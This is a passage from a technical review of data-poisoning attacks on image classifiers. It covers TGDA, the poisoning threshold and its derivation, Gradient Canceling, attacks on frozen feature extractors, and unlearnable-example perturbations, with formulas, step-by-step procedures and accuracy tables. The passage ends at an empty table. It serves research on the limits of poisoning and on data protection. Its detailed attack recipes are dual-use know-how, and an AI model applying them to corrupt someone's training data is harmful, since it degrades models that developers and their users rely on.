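The zero-sum objective weakened the attack most, as the previous section described. The attacker also has to simulate the developer's retraining. If its copy of the model never trains on the poison, the damage almost vanishes, even though the attacker still uses the total derivative. Simulating a single developer step per round restores most of the damage. Resetting the copy to its clean weights every round weakens the attack, presumably because the effects of earlier poison can't build up.

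Letting the developer move first more than halved the damage to the convolutional network. A developer who moves first anticipates the attacker, which ordinary training does not do, so the result is more relevant to possible defences than to current practice.

Running more attacker steps can strengthen the attack, but not reliably. Twenty attacker steps for each developer step gave the strongest attack but took ten times as much computation as the standard setting. Twenty steps each for the attacker and the developer gave a weaker attack than the standard setting. Lu and colleagues argue that extra attacker steps solve the outer problem better, which explains the first result but not the second.

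Pretraining the generator raised the damage to logistic regression from 0.26 points to 2.79. Lu and colleagues conclude that poison needs to resemble clean data, but that can't be a general rule, because gradient canceling does much more damage when it can use images outside the normal range. A more likely explanation is that an untrained generator outputs noise, and the optimizer never gets from there to effective poison.

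The images that TGDA made against the two networks look almost like ordinary digits, while those it made against logistic regression look odd. Lu and colleagues suggest that their generator may not be expressive enough to produce very strong poison against the networks. If so, part of the networks' apparent resistance comes from the generator's limits.

### Poison made for the wrong model

An attacker who doesn't know the developer's model has to prepare the poison on a surrogate. Lu and colleagues tested every pairing of their three MNIST models. Poison made on logistic regression lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by 0.12 points and the convolutional network's by 0.27. Poison made on the three-layer network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 0.13 points and the convolutional network's by 0.62.

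Poison made on the convolutional network worked on all three models, with drops of 3.22 points for logistic regression, 1.47 for the three-layer network and 1.11 for the convolutional network itself. At least on MNIST and with access to the training data, an attacker would therefore do best to make the poison on the most complex of these models.

The 3.22-point drop in accuracy is also larger than the 2.79-point drop TGDA achieved when it attacked logistic regression directly. TGDA had therefore missed better poison even for a model with a single minimum, where its formula should be most accurate. Gradient canceling later lowered the same model's accuracy by about 23 points at the same poisoning ratio.

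### More poison, modestly more damage

The attacker optimizes the generator's weights, so the running time doesn't grow with the amount of poison, and Lu and colleagues could test very large poisoning ratios. In their 2023 paper, they also ran TGDA on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small training photographs, against ResNet-34, a deeper version of ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 66.65%. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points.

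| Victim | 3% ratio | 10% ratio | 100% ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.79 | 4.01 | 8.97 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 1.11 | 1.31 | 4.76 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.54 | 6.28 | 17.21 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.42 | 6.52 | 14.33 |

Increasing the poison 33-fold, from 3% to 100% of the clean data, increased the damage only three- to fourfold. The convolutional network still classified more than 94% of digits correctly when half of its training images were poison. Those images did far more harm than the same number of mislabelled digits, but an attacker who can supply half of a developer's data is in an unusually strong position.

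### Attacks since 2024

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks on developers who download a trained network, freeze it, and train only a new linear layer on top, so the developer's training problem is again linear. With 3% poison and no limits on the poison images, TGDA lowered the accuracy of such a classifier on CIFAR-10 by 4.28 points when the frozen network was trained on CIFAR-10 and by 5.19 points when it was trained on ImageNet. When the poison had to stay close to real images, the drops were 2.19 and 3.32 points.

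Another experiment compared a generator with image-by-image optimization, giving both methods the same target, a set of harmful poisoned features. These features are the numbers that the frozen network passes to the linear layer. The first method trained a decoder network to turn the features back into images. The second adjusted each image until the frozen network's output approached the target, with a penalty for differing from a real photograph.

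| Method, 3% poison ratio | Frozen network trained on CIFAR-10 | Frozen network trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder network | 4.22 | 5.11 |
| Image by image, stronger penalty | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Image by image, weaker penalty | 12.44 | 33.45 |

The decoder did much less damage in both cases. Its images looked fine, but the features the frozen network computed from them were still far from the target. In this experiment, the attack lost most of its strength when one network produced all the poison.

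None of the generator-based or game-theoretic attacks published since 2024 that add indiscriminate poison to clean data appears to have been tested in ImageNet-size training from scratch. The frozen ImageNet network is not an exception, because it was trained on clean data and the poisoned stage used 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Engstrom and colleagues' metagradient attack used 40,000. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) studies partly poisoned datasets, but its attacker perturbs existing images instead of adding new ones.

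Generators have been used on ImageNet for targeted and backdoor attacks, which need only a narrow change in the model's behaviour. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) made poison for both with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. On ImageNet, with ResNet-18 as the victim, its targeted attack succeeded far more often than Witches' Brew, even with few poisoned images.

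The computation required is one obstacle to doing the same with indiscriminate poison. Lu and colleagues said in 2022 that TGDA still took a lot of computation for networks like ResNet and datasets like ImageNet. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, 37 times as many as the 35,000 in their CIFAR-10 experiment. If the running time grew only in proportion to the number of images, the attack would take around 47,000 hours on the GPUs they used, before allowing for ImageNet's larger pictures. Newer chips would cut that time considerably. Lu's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (2025), builds on these papers and still describes neural networks as significantly more robust to such attacks than linear models.

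## Is there a minimum amount of poison needed to produce a damaged model?

TGDA did only modest damage to neural networks, but that doesn't rule out more damage from a stronger attack. In 2023, Lu and colleagues chose a set of damaged weights in advance, called the target parameters, and worked out how much poison any attacker would need to make training stop there. For logistic regression, a short formula gives this amount. They also used the idea to build a much stronger attack.

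### Overwriting the weights

Someone who breaks into a developer's servers can damage a model without poison by changing its weights directly. One method, gradient-based parameter corruption (GradPC), moves the weights in a direction that raises the loss, up to a fixed limit on the size of the change. Lu and colleagues used it to measure how much harm a change of a given size can do, and compared it with TGDA at a 3% poison ratio on MNIST. The table gives the size of each change relative to the size of the original weights, and accuracy drops in percentage points.

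| Model | Weight change from TGDA | Drop from TGDA | Drop from GradPC, 50% change | Drop from GradPC, 100% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 245% | 2.79 | 22.55 | 70.87 |
| Three-layer network | 55% | 1.50 | 20.03 | 66.90 |
| Convolutional network | 74% | 1.11 | 24.78 | 86.15 |

TGDA moved the three-layer network's weights about as far as the smaller GradPC change did, yet it caused less than a tenth of the damage. Even random changes were worse than TGDA's. When Lu and colleagues altered the weights at random by 10% of their size, the convolutional network lost 27 points. (GradPC cost it only 0.44 points at that size, which is odd for a method designed to find harmful changes.)

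The likely reason is that TGDA can affect the weights only through training. At a 3% ratio, about 97% of the training set is still clean, and training keeps adjusting the weights to fit it. The weights can change a lot and the model can still end up classifying clean images well.

### When can training stop at the target?

Training settles where the gradient of the loss is zero. Let $w$ be the target parameters, $g_c$ the average gradient over the clean data at $w$, and $g_p$ the average gradient over the poison at $w$. Lu and colleagues call the target reachable at poison ratio ε if some choice of poison gives

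$$g_c + \varepsilon\, g_p = 0$$

The target $w$ is a bad set of weights for the clean data, so $g_c$ is not zero and training on clean data alone would move the model away from $w$. The poison has to supply an equal and opposite gradient. A larger ε makes this easier, and a target reachable at one ratio is reachable at every higher one. If the attacker alters the whole dataset (λ = 1), $g_c$ drops out.

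*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) had already given a lower bound on the number of poisoned points needed to produce a chosen classifier. With fewer points, some other classifier always has a lower loss than the chosen one on the combined clean and poisoned data. Lu and colleagues point out that this bound may be hard to compute even for logistic regression. Their own bound can be computed from only the target weights and the gradient on the clean data, without training.

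### The threshold for logistic regression

Take a logistic regression model with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The margin of an example is $m = y\,(w \cdot x)$. It is positive when the model is right and grows with the model's confidence. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its gradient with respect to the weights is

$$-\frac{y\,x}{1+e^{m}}$$

The condition $g_c + \varepsilon g_p = 0$ is really one equation for each weight. Multiplying each equation by the matching target weight and adding them all up leaves a single equation. In that sum, an example with margin $m$ contributes $-m/(1+e^m)$, so

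$$w \cdot g_c \;=\; \varepsilon \times \text{average over the poison of } \frac{m}{1+e^{m}}$$

The target and the clean data fix the left side. The attacker controls the right side, but only within limits. The quantity $m/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is the margin, is 0.269 at a margin of 1, peaks at about 0.278 at 1.28, and falls to 0.142 at 3 and below 0.001 at 10. Moving a poisoned example outward makes its features larger, which strengthens its gradient, but also makes the model more confident about the example, which weakens the gradient. Beyond a margin of 1.28, the second effect is larger.

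No average can exceed the peak, so the attacker needs

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \max\left\{\frac{w \cdot g_c}{0.278},\; 0\right\}$$

This τ is the poisoning threshold. The constant is $W(1/e)$, a value of Lambert's W function. No poison can make training settle at the target below τ, but some poison always can above it if the features can take any value. The attacker can put every poisoned example at the same point, in line with the clean gradient and at the right distance. Training then ends at the target because the logistic loss is convex.

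The threshold exists because of the shape of the loss. In least-squares regression, which predicts a number and penalizes the squared error, an example's gradient grows without limit as the example moves away from the rest. Lu and colleagues show that an attacker can then reach any target model with any poisoning ratio above zero. In their test on synthetic data, the attack always reached the target, and smaller amounts of poison lay further from the clean points. The common classification losses, including the SVM's, all limit how strongly a correctly classified example can pull on the model, so they typically have a threshold.

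### A worked example

Suppose the target model misclassifies every clean example with a margin of −1. Each example contributes $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$ to $w \cdot g_c$. Dividing by 0.278 gives τ ≈ 2.63, so the attacker needs 263 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones.

If the attacker divides all the target weights by 100, the model still gets everything wrong, because its predictions depend only on the sign of its score. The margins, however, shrink to −0.01. Each clean example then contributes only 0.00502, and τ falls to 0.018, so less than 2% poison could produce a model with no correct answers. By shrinking the target further, the attacker could make the required ratio as small as they liked.

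However, the poison must have a margin of about 1.28 under the same tiny weights, which puts it 128 times further out than the clean examples.

Suppose instead that the poison can lie no further out than the clean examples. If those sit at margin $-m$, the best the attacker can do is to put the poison at $+m$ (for any $m$ up to 1.28). The required ratio is then

$$\frac{m/(1+e^{-m})}{m/(1+e^{m})} = e^{m}$$

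If the poisoned and clean examples are the same distance from the target model's decision boundary, the poisoned examples must always outnumber the clean ones to produce that model. The target model misclassifies the clean examples and classifies the poisoned ones correctly, so each clean example has a stronger gradient than each poisoned one, and a minority of poisoned examples can't offset the clean data.

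| Margin of the clean examples | Minimum ratio, poison anywhere | Distance of that poison, relative to clean examples | Minimum ratio, poison no further out than clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 263% | 1.28 times | 272% |
| −0.1 | 19% | 12.8 times | 111% |
| −0.01 | 1.8% | 128 times | 101% |

The tiny weights also make the attack fragile. At a margin of 0.01, the model gives each of its answers a probability of only 50.25%, so stopping training slightly early could produce quite different predictions.

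An attacker who aims for less damage needs much less poison. If the target model gets 20% of the clean examples wrong and 80% right, all with margins of size 1, the correct examples contribute −0.269 each, and $w \cdot g_c$ is 0.2 × 0.731 − 0.8 × 0.269 = −0.069. Because this is negative, τ is zero, and any amount of poison is enough if it can lie far enough out. If the poison's margins can't exceed 1 in size, each poisoned example can offset at most 0.731, and the attacker needs a ratio of at least 9.4%.

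For two-class logistic regression, there is no minimum amount of poison if the inputs can take any value. Limits on the inputs create a minimum, which depends heavily on how much damage the attacker wants.

Pixel values are limited in this way, typically to a range from 0 to 1, but this limit is looser than the one in the example. In a real photograph, many pixels raise the model's score while others lower it, and much of their effect cancels. An attacker can choose pixel values that all move the score in the same direction, so a valid image may have a much larger margin than any natural one.

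### Gradient Canceling

The reachability equation leads directly to an attack that Lu and colleagues call Gradient Canceling. The attacker searches for poison that makes the total gradient at the target as small as possible.

1. The attacker trains a copy of the developer's model on the clean data and uses GradPC to make several damaged versions of it, some more damaged than others.
2. The attacker computes τ for each version and can discard those that need far more poison than the budget allows. One of the rest becomes the target.
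3. The attacker computes the clean gradient $g_c$ at the target weights. This happens only once.
4. A random sample of clean images serves as the starting poison. The images keep their labels throughout.
5. The attacker computes the poison's average gradient $g_p$ at the target weights and then the squared length of $g_c + \varepsilon g_p$.
6. The attacker adjusts the pixels of every poisoned image to shorten that sum, moves any forbidden pixel values back into range if there is a limit, and returns to step 5. Lu and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds.

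The weights never change during steps 3 to 6, so the attacker doesn't have to predict how training will respond to the poison. This avoids the problem of the missing derivative, which made earlier attacks slow and inaccurate. Each update takes about as much compute as an ordinary training gradient.

The method refines the KKT attack of Koh and colleagues, which had no good source of damaged weights for neural networks. GradPC provides such weights for any model.

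On small problems, Gradient Canceling began to succeed at about the threshold poison ratio, τ. One test used 200 points clustered around the four corners of a square, with target parameters that misclassified every point. The attack reduced logistic regression's accuracy from 100% to 0% when the poison ratio was at least τ, and failed otherwise. On 1,000 synthetic points with ten features, and on MNIST images of 1s and 7s, it also came close to the target once the ratio passed τ. With more features, it tended to need somewhat more poison than τ, which Lu and colleagues attributed to the harder optimization.

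The main experiments used larger models. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points. The second column shows the drop the target parameters themselves would cause, and the last shows the drop Gradient Canceling achieved when the poison ratio equaled τ.

| Victim | Target's own drop | TGDA, 3% | Gradient matching, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 3% | τ | Gradient Canceling at τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
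| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.87 | 2.79 | 3.33 | 22.97 | 115% | 69.66 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 20.03 | 1.50 | 2.82 | 6.10 | 248% | 19.05 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.78 | 1.11 | 2.01 | 9.55 | 98% | 23.77 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 5.54 | 6.01 | 13.73 | 129% | 19.98 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.77 | 4.42 | 5.53 | 13.22 | 108% | 22.79 |

Gradient matching is the Witches' Brew technique, adapted to lower overall accuracy. It matches the direction of a harmful gradient but not its length, and nothing guarantees where training will end.

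At a 3% poisoning ratio, Gradient Canceling did at least twice as much damage as either rival on every model, so TGDA's weak results were partly due to poor searching. At a ratio of τ, the attack came within two points of the target's own damage in every case, but this took a great deal of poison. For ResNet-18, the ratio was 129%, which means that 56% of the training images were poisoned.

Damage also appeared far below the threshold τ. At a poisoning ratio of 3%, ResNet-18's accuracy had already fallen by 13.73 points, almost two thirds of the drop the target would have caused. Raising the ratio to 100% increased the drop only to 18.33 points, and at that ratio TGDA was almost as strong, with a drop of 17.21 points.

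A better target can make the same amount of poison more harmful. In a further test on MNIST, Lu and colleagues halved the target weights, which lowered τ from 115% to 54% for logistic regression and from 98% to 42% for the convolutional network. At a 3% ratio, the accuracy drop rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points for logistic regression and from 9.55 to 12.03 for the convolutional network. (With 100% poison, logistic regression lost 79.55 points, more than the target's own 70.87, so training must have ended somewhere other than the target.)

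### Did the poisoned images stay within the valid range?

The poison behind these results could take any pixel values, including ones brighter than white or darker than black, which an ordinary image file can't store. The poisoned CIFAR-10 images still looked much like the originals. Someone posting such images on the web would have to bring the pixel values back into range, which would weaken the attack somewhat.

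Lu and colleagues measured that loss on MNIST by clipping the poison to the range of the clean images. The table shows the accuracy drops before and after clipping.

| Victim | 3% ratio | 10% ratio | 100% ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.79 → 11.28 | 63.83 → 26.77 | 67.01 → 28.99 |
| Three-layer network | 6.10 → 3.25 | 9.77 → 5.10 | 12.05 → 6.53 |
| Convolutional network | 9.55 → 5.87 | 20.10 → 12.50 | 23.80 → 13.32 |

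(The paper gives the first unclipped figure as 22.97 in one place and 22.79 in another.)

Clipping removed between 38% and 58% of the damage, but the remaining damage was still large by the standards of this field. With 3% clipped poison, the convolutional network lost about five times as much accuracy as it did to TGDA, and all three models lost more than 3 percentage points. Clipped poison was also harder for an outlier filter to remove.

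The paper reports no results with clipped pixel values for ResNet-18 or ResNet-34, so the 13.73-point drop is not evidence about images that an attacker could publish. In the CIFAR-10 test by Engstrom and colleagues, which required valid images, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by less than one point, while their own attack lowered it by 14. They used a different network and a much shorter training run, so clipping may not explain the whole difference between the two Gradient Canceling results. Still, the limit on pixel values seems to weaken Gradient Canceling much more than it weakens poisoning in general.

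This fits the theory fairly well. At a ratio far below τ, cancelling the clean gradient requires extreme examples, which the attacker can't use if pixel values are bounded. An attacker who will accept any damaged model, rather than one particular set of weights, can aim for damage that valid images can cause.

### What the threshold leaves open

The formula for τ is exact only for models with two classes and a linear score. Lu and colleagues proved a weaker version for more classes, in which the constant 0.278 grows with the number of classes, to about 1.1 for ten classes and 3.15 for the 200 classes in TinyImageNet. The proven minimum is lower with more classes because one poisoned example can pull against many wrong classes at once.

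The τ values in the results table are not proven minimums. They still use the two-class constant because Lu and colleagues found that it predicted the results better. The proven constant would make them about 4 times smaller for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about 11 times smaller for TinyImageNet, which gives roughly 33% for ResNet-18 and 10% for ResNet-34.

One of Lu and colleagues' own experiments shows that the two-class values can be too high. They took the weights that logistic regression had learned from MNIST with 100% TGDA poison, and used them as a target for Gradient Canceling. The two-class formula gives τ = 233% for these weights, although a ratio of 100% had produced them. The proven version gives about 59%, which is consistent. (Training may also have stopped a little short of a minimum, where the formula doesn't strictly apply.)

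For a deep network, even the proven version is only a necessary condition. It comes from the equations for the last layer and ignores those for the earlier layers, which the poison must also satisfy. There may also be no image that produces suitable features. As with the KKT attack, a zero gradient at the target doesn't mean that a deep network's training will end there.

The condition also concerns the target weights rather than the damage they do. In an example from Lu and colleagues, three training points lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1, with the outer two labelled positive and the middle one negative. Logistic regression does best by calling all three positive. Doubling its weights changes none of these predictions, so accuracy stays the same, yet the doubled weights have a threshold of 67%. With a poisoning ratio of 52%, Gradient Canceling failed to reach them at every step size tried.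 When Lu and colleagues divided the target weights by 1.1, the threshold fell to 51% and the attack succeeded at once.

For security, it matters more that an attacker with too little poison to reach one damaged model may still be able to reach another that is just as bad. A reviewer raised this objection, and Lu and colleagues accepted it. They added "Model-Targeted" to the title and wrote in the *ICML 2023 rebuttal* that below τ "it may still be possible to get similar accuracy drop". Finding the true minimum for a given amount of damage would require searching every set of weights that does that much damage for the one with the lowest threshold, which they note may not be computationally feasible.

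Lu's 2025 thesis describes the method as a way to quantify the fundamental limits of poisoning attacks. That description is fair for an attack with a fixed target, but nobody has derived a comparable limit on how much accuracy a deep network can lose to a given amount of poison.

Researchers have since applied the threshold to targeted attacks, which aim to make a model give a chosen image the attacker's label. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) uses it to estimate which test images are hard to attack, since a lower threshold should mean an easier attack. It also proposes a simpler measure, the poisoning distance, which is the smallest single gradient step from the clean model that makes the model give the image that label.

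The accuracy results also assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and has the clean training data, which Gradient Canceling needs to compute $g_c$. Lu and colleagues retrained every poisoned network from the same random starting weights, which made the comparison between attacks fair but leaves open how much of the damage depends on those weights.

### Poisoning a model built on a frozen network

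The theory fits much better when the developer trains only a linear layer on a frozen network, because the target is then only that layer's weights. Lu and colleagues tested this case in a 2024 paper.

The experiments used Gradient Canceling in three settings, all with a 3% poisoning ratio. In the first, the attacker could insert poisoned features directly, which is not a realistic attack but shows what the linear layer is vulnerable to. In the second, the attacker had to supply images but could use any pixel values. In the third, pixel values had to stay within the normal range, and there was a penalty for differing from a real photograph. All three settings used CIFAR-10 image classification, and the figures are accuracy drops in percentage points.

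| Attack | Frozen network trained on CIFAR-10 | Frozen network trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the linear layer overwritten (GradPC) | 36.56 | 43.64 |
| Poisoned features | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Poisoned images, no limits | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Poisoned images, with limits | 2.50 | 4.40 |

An attacker with direct access to the features did essentially as much damage with 3% poison as by overwriting the weights. The poisoned features were only slightly larger than normal ones, at least for the network trained on CIFAR-10. The linear layer is therefore easy to damage, and most of the protection comes from the step between images and features.

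As in the worked example, the images without pixel limits had more extreme values when there were fewer of them. At a 3% ratio, their pixel values were about 100 times larger than normal for the network trained on CIFAR-10 and about 290 times larger for the one trained on ImageNet. At a 100% ratio, they were only 5 and 14 times larger. Unlike the poison for ResNet-18 trained from scratch, these images looked like meaningless noise, and a simple check on pixel values would catch them. When pixel values were limited, even a 100% ratio lowered accuracy by only 14.38 and 16.98 points.

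Lu and colleagues did better with the image-by-image method from the previous section, which lowered the accuracy of the model built on the ImageNet network by 21.53 points with the stronger penalty and 33.45 with the weaker one. Much of that drop came from images that fell outside the intended range, 181 of the 1,500 with the stronger penalty and 274 with the weaker one. When Lu and colleagues removed those images before training, the drops shrank to 7.21 and 6.65 points, so the attack with the weaker penalty was no longer the more damaging one.

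The pattern was the same with a more accurate frozen network, a vision transformer (a newer kind of image network) that reached 98.90% accuracy on clean data. Unlimited Gradient Canceling lowered its accuracy by 40.12 points, and the limited version lowered it by 4.28. The image-by-image attack lowered it by 6.33 points after the same filtering. All three drops are larger than the 3% ratio, but only the last two came from images that could pass a basic check.

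Both the 2024 paper and the thesis suggest that models are easier to poison when the frozen network learned from a different dataset, and every attack in the comparison did more damage in that case. However, the two frozen networks also differed in depth, training method and number of features (512 against 2,048), so the experiments can't isolate the effect of the change in dataset.

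## How can small changes to every training image destroy accuracy?

The attacks described so far add poison to an otherwise clean training set. People who publish their own images can instead alter every image slightly before releasing it. The images still look normal and keep their correct labels, but a network trained on them does badly on unaltered images. Researchers call such data unlearnable examples. The strongest versions lower ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 94% to 6%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

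People who alter every image in a dataset usually do so to protect it. Companies collect photographs from the web without asking, some of them to train face recognition systems, and the owners may want pictures that people can look at but nobody can train on. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) describes a company that publishes dashcam footage protected in this way. Anyone can download it, but only approved research labs receive a secret key, which lets them confirm that the footage is protected and then remove the protection. In this literature, the attacker is the data owner and the victim is a developer who trains without permission.

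### Adversarial perturbations and the pixel limit

Many of the methods borrow from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a trained classifier err. To make one, the attacker holds the classifier's weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard procedure, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has changed by more than a fixed limit, and repeats.

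The usual limit on the change to each colour value is 8/255. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each may rise or fall by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. People rarely notice such a change.

Small changes can have a large effect because they add up across an image's many pixels. Suppose a linear model scores a CIFAR-10 image using 3,072 weights, each 0.1 in size. Moving every colour value by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 9.6. In logistic regression, that could take the score from 5 (99.3% confidence in the right answer) to −4.6 (1%). Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.2.

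### Error-minimizing perturbations

An adversarial example raises the loss of a trained model. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) introduced perturbations that do the opposite, lowering the loss while a model is still training. Training changes the weights less as the loss approaches zero, so if a perturbation brings the loss on an image close to zero early on, the network tends to learn little from the image itself.

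Write $\delta_i$ for the change to image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, $\ell$ for the loss on one image, and $b$ for the pixel limit. The attacker solves

$$\min_{w}\;\min_{\delta}\;\sum_i \ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,w), \qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le b$$

where $\|\delta_i\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value. Both minimizations lower the same training loss, so this avoids the conflict between attacker and developer that makes the bilevel problem hard. The procedure alternates between them.

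1. The attacker starts with a surrogate network and the clean images.
2. The surrogate trains for a small number of steps on the images with their current perturbations.
3. The attacker freezes the surrogate and uses PGD to adjust every perturbation, this time in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the surrogate's error on the altered images falls below a preset level.

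The surrogate probably needs to train in short bursts because a fully trained one would already have a loss near zero, so the perturbations would have nothing left to reduce.

The sample-wise version gives each image its own perturbation, while the class-wise version uses one for all images of a class, so the attacker needs only ten for CIFAR-10. A new ResNet-18 trained for 60 passes over the altered data reached 19.93% test accuracy with sample-wise perturbations and 16.42% with class-wise ones, compared with nearly 95% when trained on clean data. Class-wise perturbations are easy to apply to new photographs, but averaging the images of a class reveals them, so many later studies leave them out.

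*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) extended the method to work against adversarial training, in which the network trains on images perturbed to raise its loss. This counteracts the attacker's noise, which lowers the loss, so the network learns from the images after all. The extended method has three levels of optimization. One perturbs each image to raise the loss, another chooses noise that keeps the loss low despite that perturbation, and the third trains the surrogate on the result.

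### Error-maximizing perturbations

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, used ordinary adversarial examples as training data. They trained one network on clean images, froze its weights $w_c$, and ran 250 steps of PGD on every image to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_i \ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,w_c), \qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le b$$

The altered images were released with their original labels. Because the attacker never updates the network, each image can be processed separately, which suits a company that receives new photographs every day. However, the attacker first needs a model trained on clean data.

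This untargeted version can push an image towards any wrong class. Fowl and colleagues also tried a class-targeted version that assigns each class a different wrong class and pushes all its images towards that one. For example, it might push every dog towards "cat" and every cat towards "ship". The table gives ResNet-18's test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and limit | Clean | Untargeted | Class-targeted |
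|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 94.56 | 40.14 | 23.79 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.56 | 6.25 | 7.25 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 66.56 | 45.07 | 3.57 |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 66.56 | 36.63 | 1.45 |

The choice between untargeted and class-targeted attacks matters far more on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Fowl and colleagues found that untargeted attacks there can push images into a fairly small number of classes. If images from fifty classes all acquire traces of the same wrong class, those traces don't help the network tell the fifty classes apart, so it has to learn from the genuine content. The class-targeted attack gives each class its own kind of trace, which predicts the label perfectly. Fowl and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and it is consistent with the results on ten classes, where the untargeted attack was as strong as the targeted one at 8/255, though not at 4/255.

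Accuracy can fall below random guessing partly because a network that has learned to label faint cat-like features "dog" will label real cats "dog" too. Fowl and colleagues observed this kind of confusion.

### Other ways to make the perturbations

**Autoencoders.** Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, trained a generator network that takes a clean image and outputs its perturbation. The generator's last layer keeps the perturbation within the limit. Each of 500 rounds starts with a new classifier, which trains on the altered images while the attacker records its weights at every step. Then, from each saved set of weights in turn, the attacker computes one further training step on the altered images, measures the updated classifier's loss on clean images, and adjusts the generator to raise that loss.

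Looking one training step ahead connects the poison to the clean loss, which plain gradient ascent fails to do, but it ignores later training. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to about 8/255, a small convolutional network's accuracy fell from 77.28% to 28.77%. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.32% to 0.25%, but the limit was 0.3, or about 77 of the 255 grey levels, which is not a small change. In a two-class ImageNet test, bulbuls against jellyfish, a limit of 0.1 reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 54.2%, close to chance, though the result varied considerably between runs.

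**Neural tangent kernels.** Neural tangent generalization attacks (NTGA), which Yuan and Wu proposed in 2021, replace the surrogate with an idealized network whose layers are infinitely wide. Theory gives the average predictions of such a network after any amount of training, so the attacker doesn't have to train it. The predictions depend on a kernel,

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\nabla_w f(x_i;w)\cdot\nabla_w f(x_j;w)\right]$$

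where $f$ is the network's output and the average runs over random starting weights. The kernel measures how much a training step on one image would change the prediction for another. The held-out loss becomes an explicit function of the altered images, and the attacker can raise it with ordinary gradient steps.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, say NTGA transfers well between architectures because the idealized network doesn't represent any particular one. They also report that several other methods now outperform it. In one study they cite, ResNet-18 trained on NTGA images still reached 40.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In another, NTGA took 5.2 hours to generate its perturbations, compared with half an hour for the error-maximizing method.

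**Gradient matching.** The technique that Geiping and colleagues developed for targeted attacks also works on a whole dataset. In *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) explain that running many targeted attacks would not do general damage, because some alter up to 10% of the training data to change a single prediction. Instead, they calculated the gradient that would teach a clean network to avoid the right answer on every image, then perturbed the images until the images' ordinary training gradient pointed in nearly the same direction.

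A new ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.16% to 36.83% when it trained with the recipe the attackers expected. With a different recipe, it reached 55.34%. On the full ImageNet dataset, accuracy fell from 65.70% to 37.58% with changes to the images limited to 8/255.

In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues generated autoregressive noise without a surrogate model or optimization. Each noise value is a weighted sum of the eight values before it in a 3-by-3 window, with separate weights for each class and each of the three colour channels. The generator fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers, applies this rule across the rest of the image, discards the random edge, and scales the result to a fixed magnitude. Two images of the same class therefore get different noise that follows the same rule.

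A convolutional network can easily detect such a rule. In a one-dimensional version, class A's rule might be that each number is the average of the previous two. Starting from 4 and 0, the sequence continues 2, 1, 1.5. A filter that averages two neighbours and subtracts the next number gives exactly zero everywhere in this sequence. Class B's rule might be that each number is 1.5 times the previous number minus half the one before that. From the same start, the sequence continues −2, −3, −3.5, and the class A filter gives 4, 2 and 1. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built a three-layer network by hand that perfectly identified the rules for their image noise.

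The method needs neither a trained model nor the rest of the dataset. The same ten sets of rules reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 11.75% on CIFAR-10, 11.65% on STL-10 (another set of object photographs) and 6.77% on SVHN (a set of house-number photographs), where its clean accuracy was 96.40%.

**Filters.** Convolution-based unlearnable datasets (CUDA, 2023) blur each image with a small random filter shared by all images in its class. In *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024) improved on CUDA with imperfect restoration poisoning (IRP). They fit a second filter for each class to recover the original pixels from the blurred images, then apply both filters to the clean images. The recovery is always incomplete, so the images are sharper but keep a trace specific to their class. On a standard similarity score where 1 means identical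 to the original, IRP images scored 0.775 and CUDA images 0.561.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The next table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with every training image altered. Each column comes from one paper, which used a single training recipe for all its results. A dash means the paper did not test the method in that comparison.

| Method | Fowl and colleagues | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
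|---|---|---|---|
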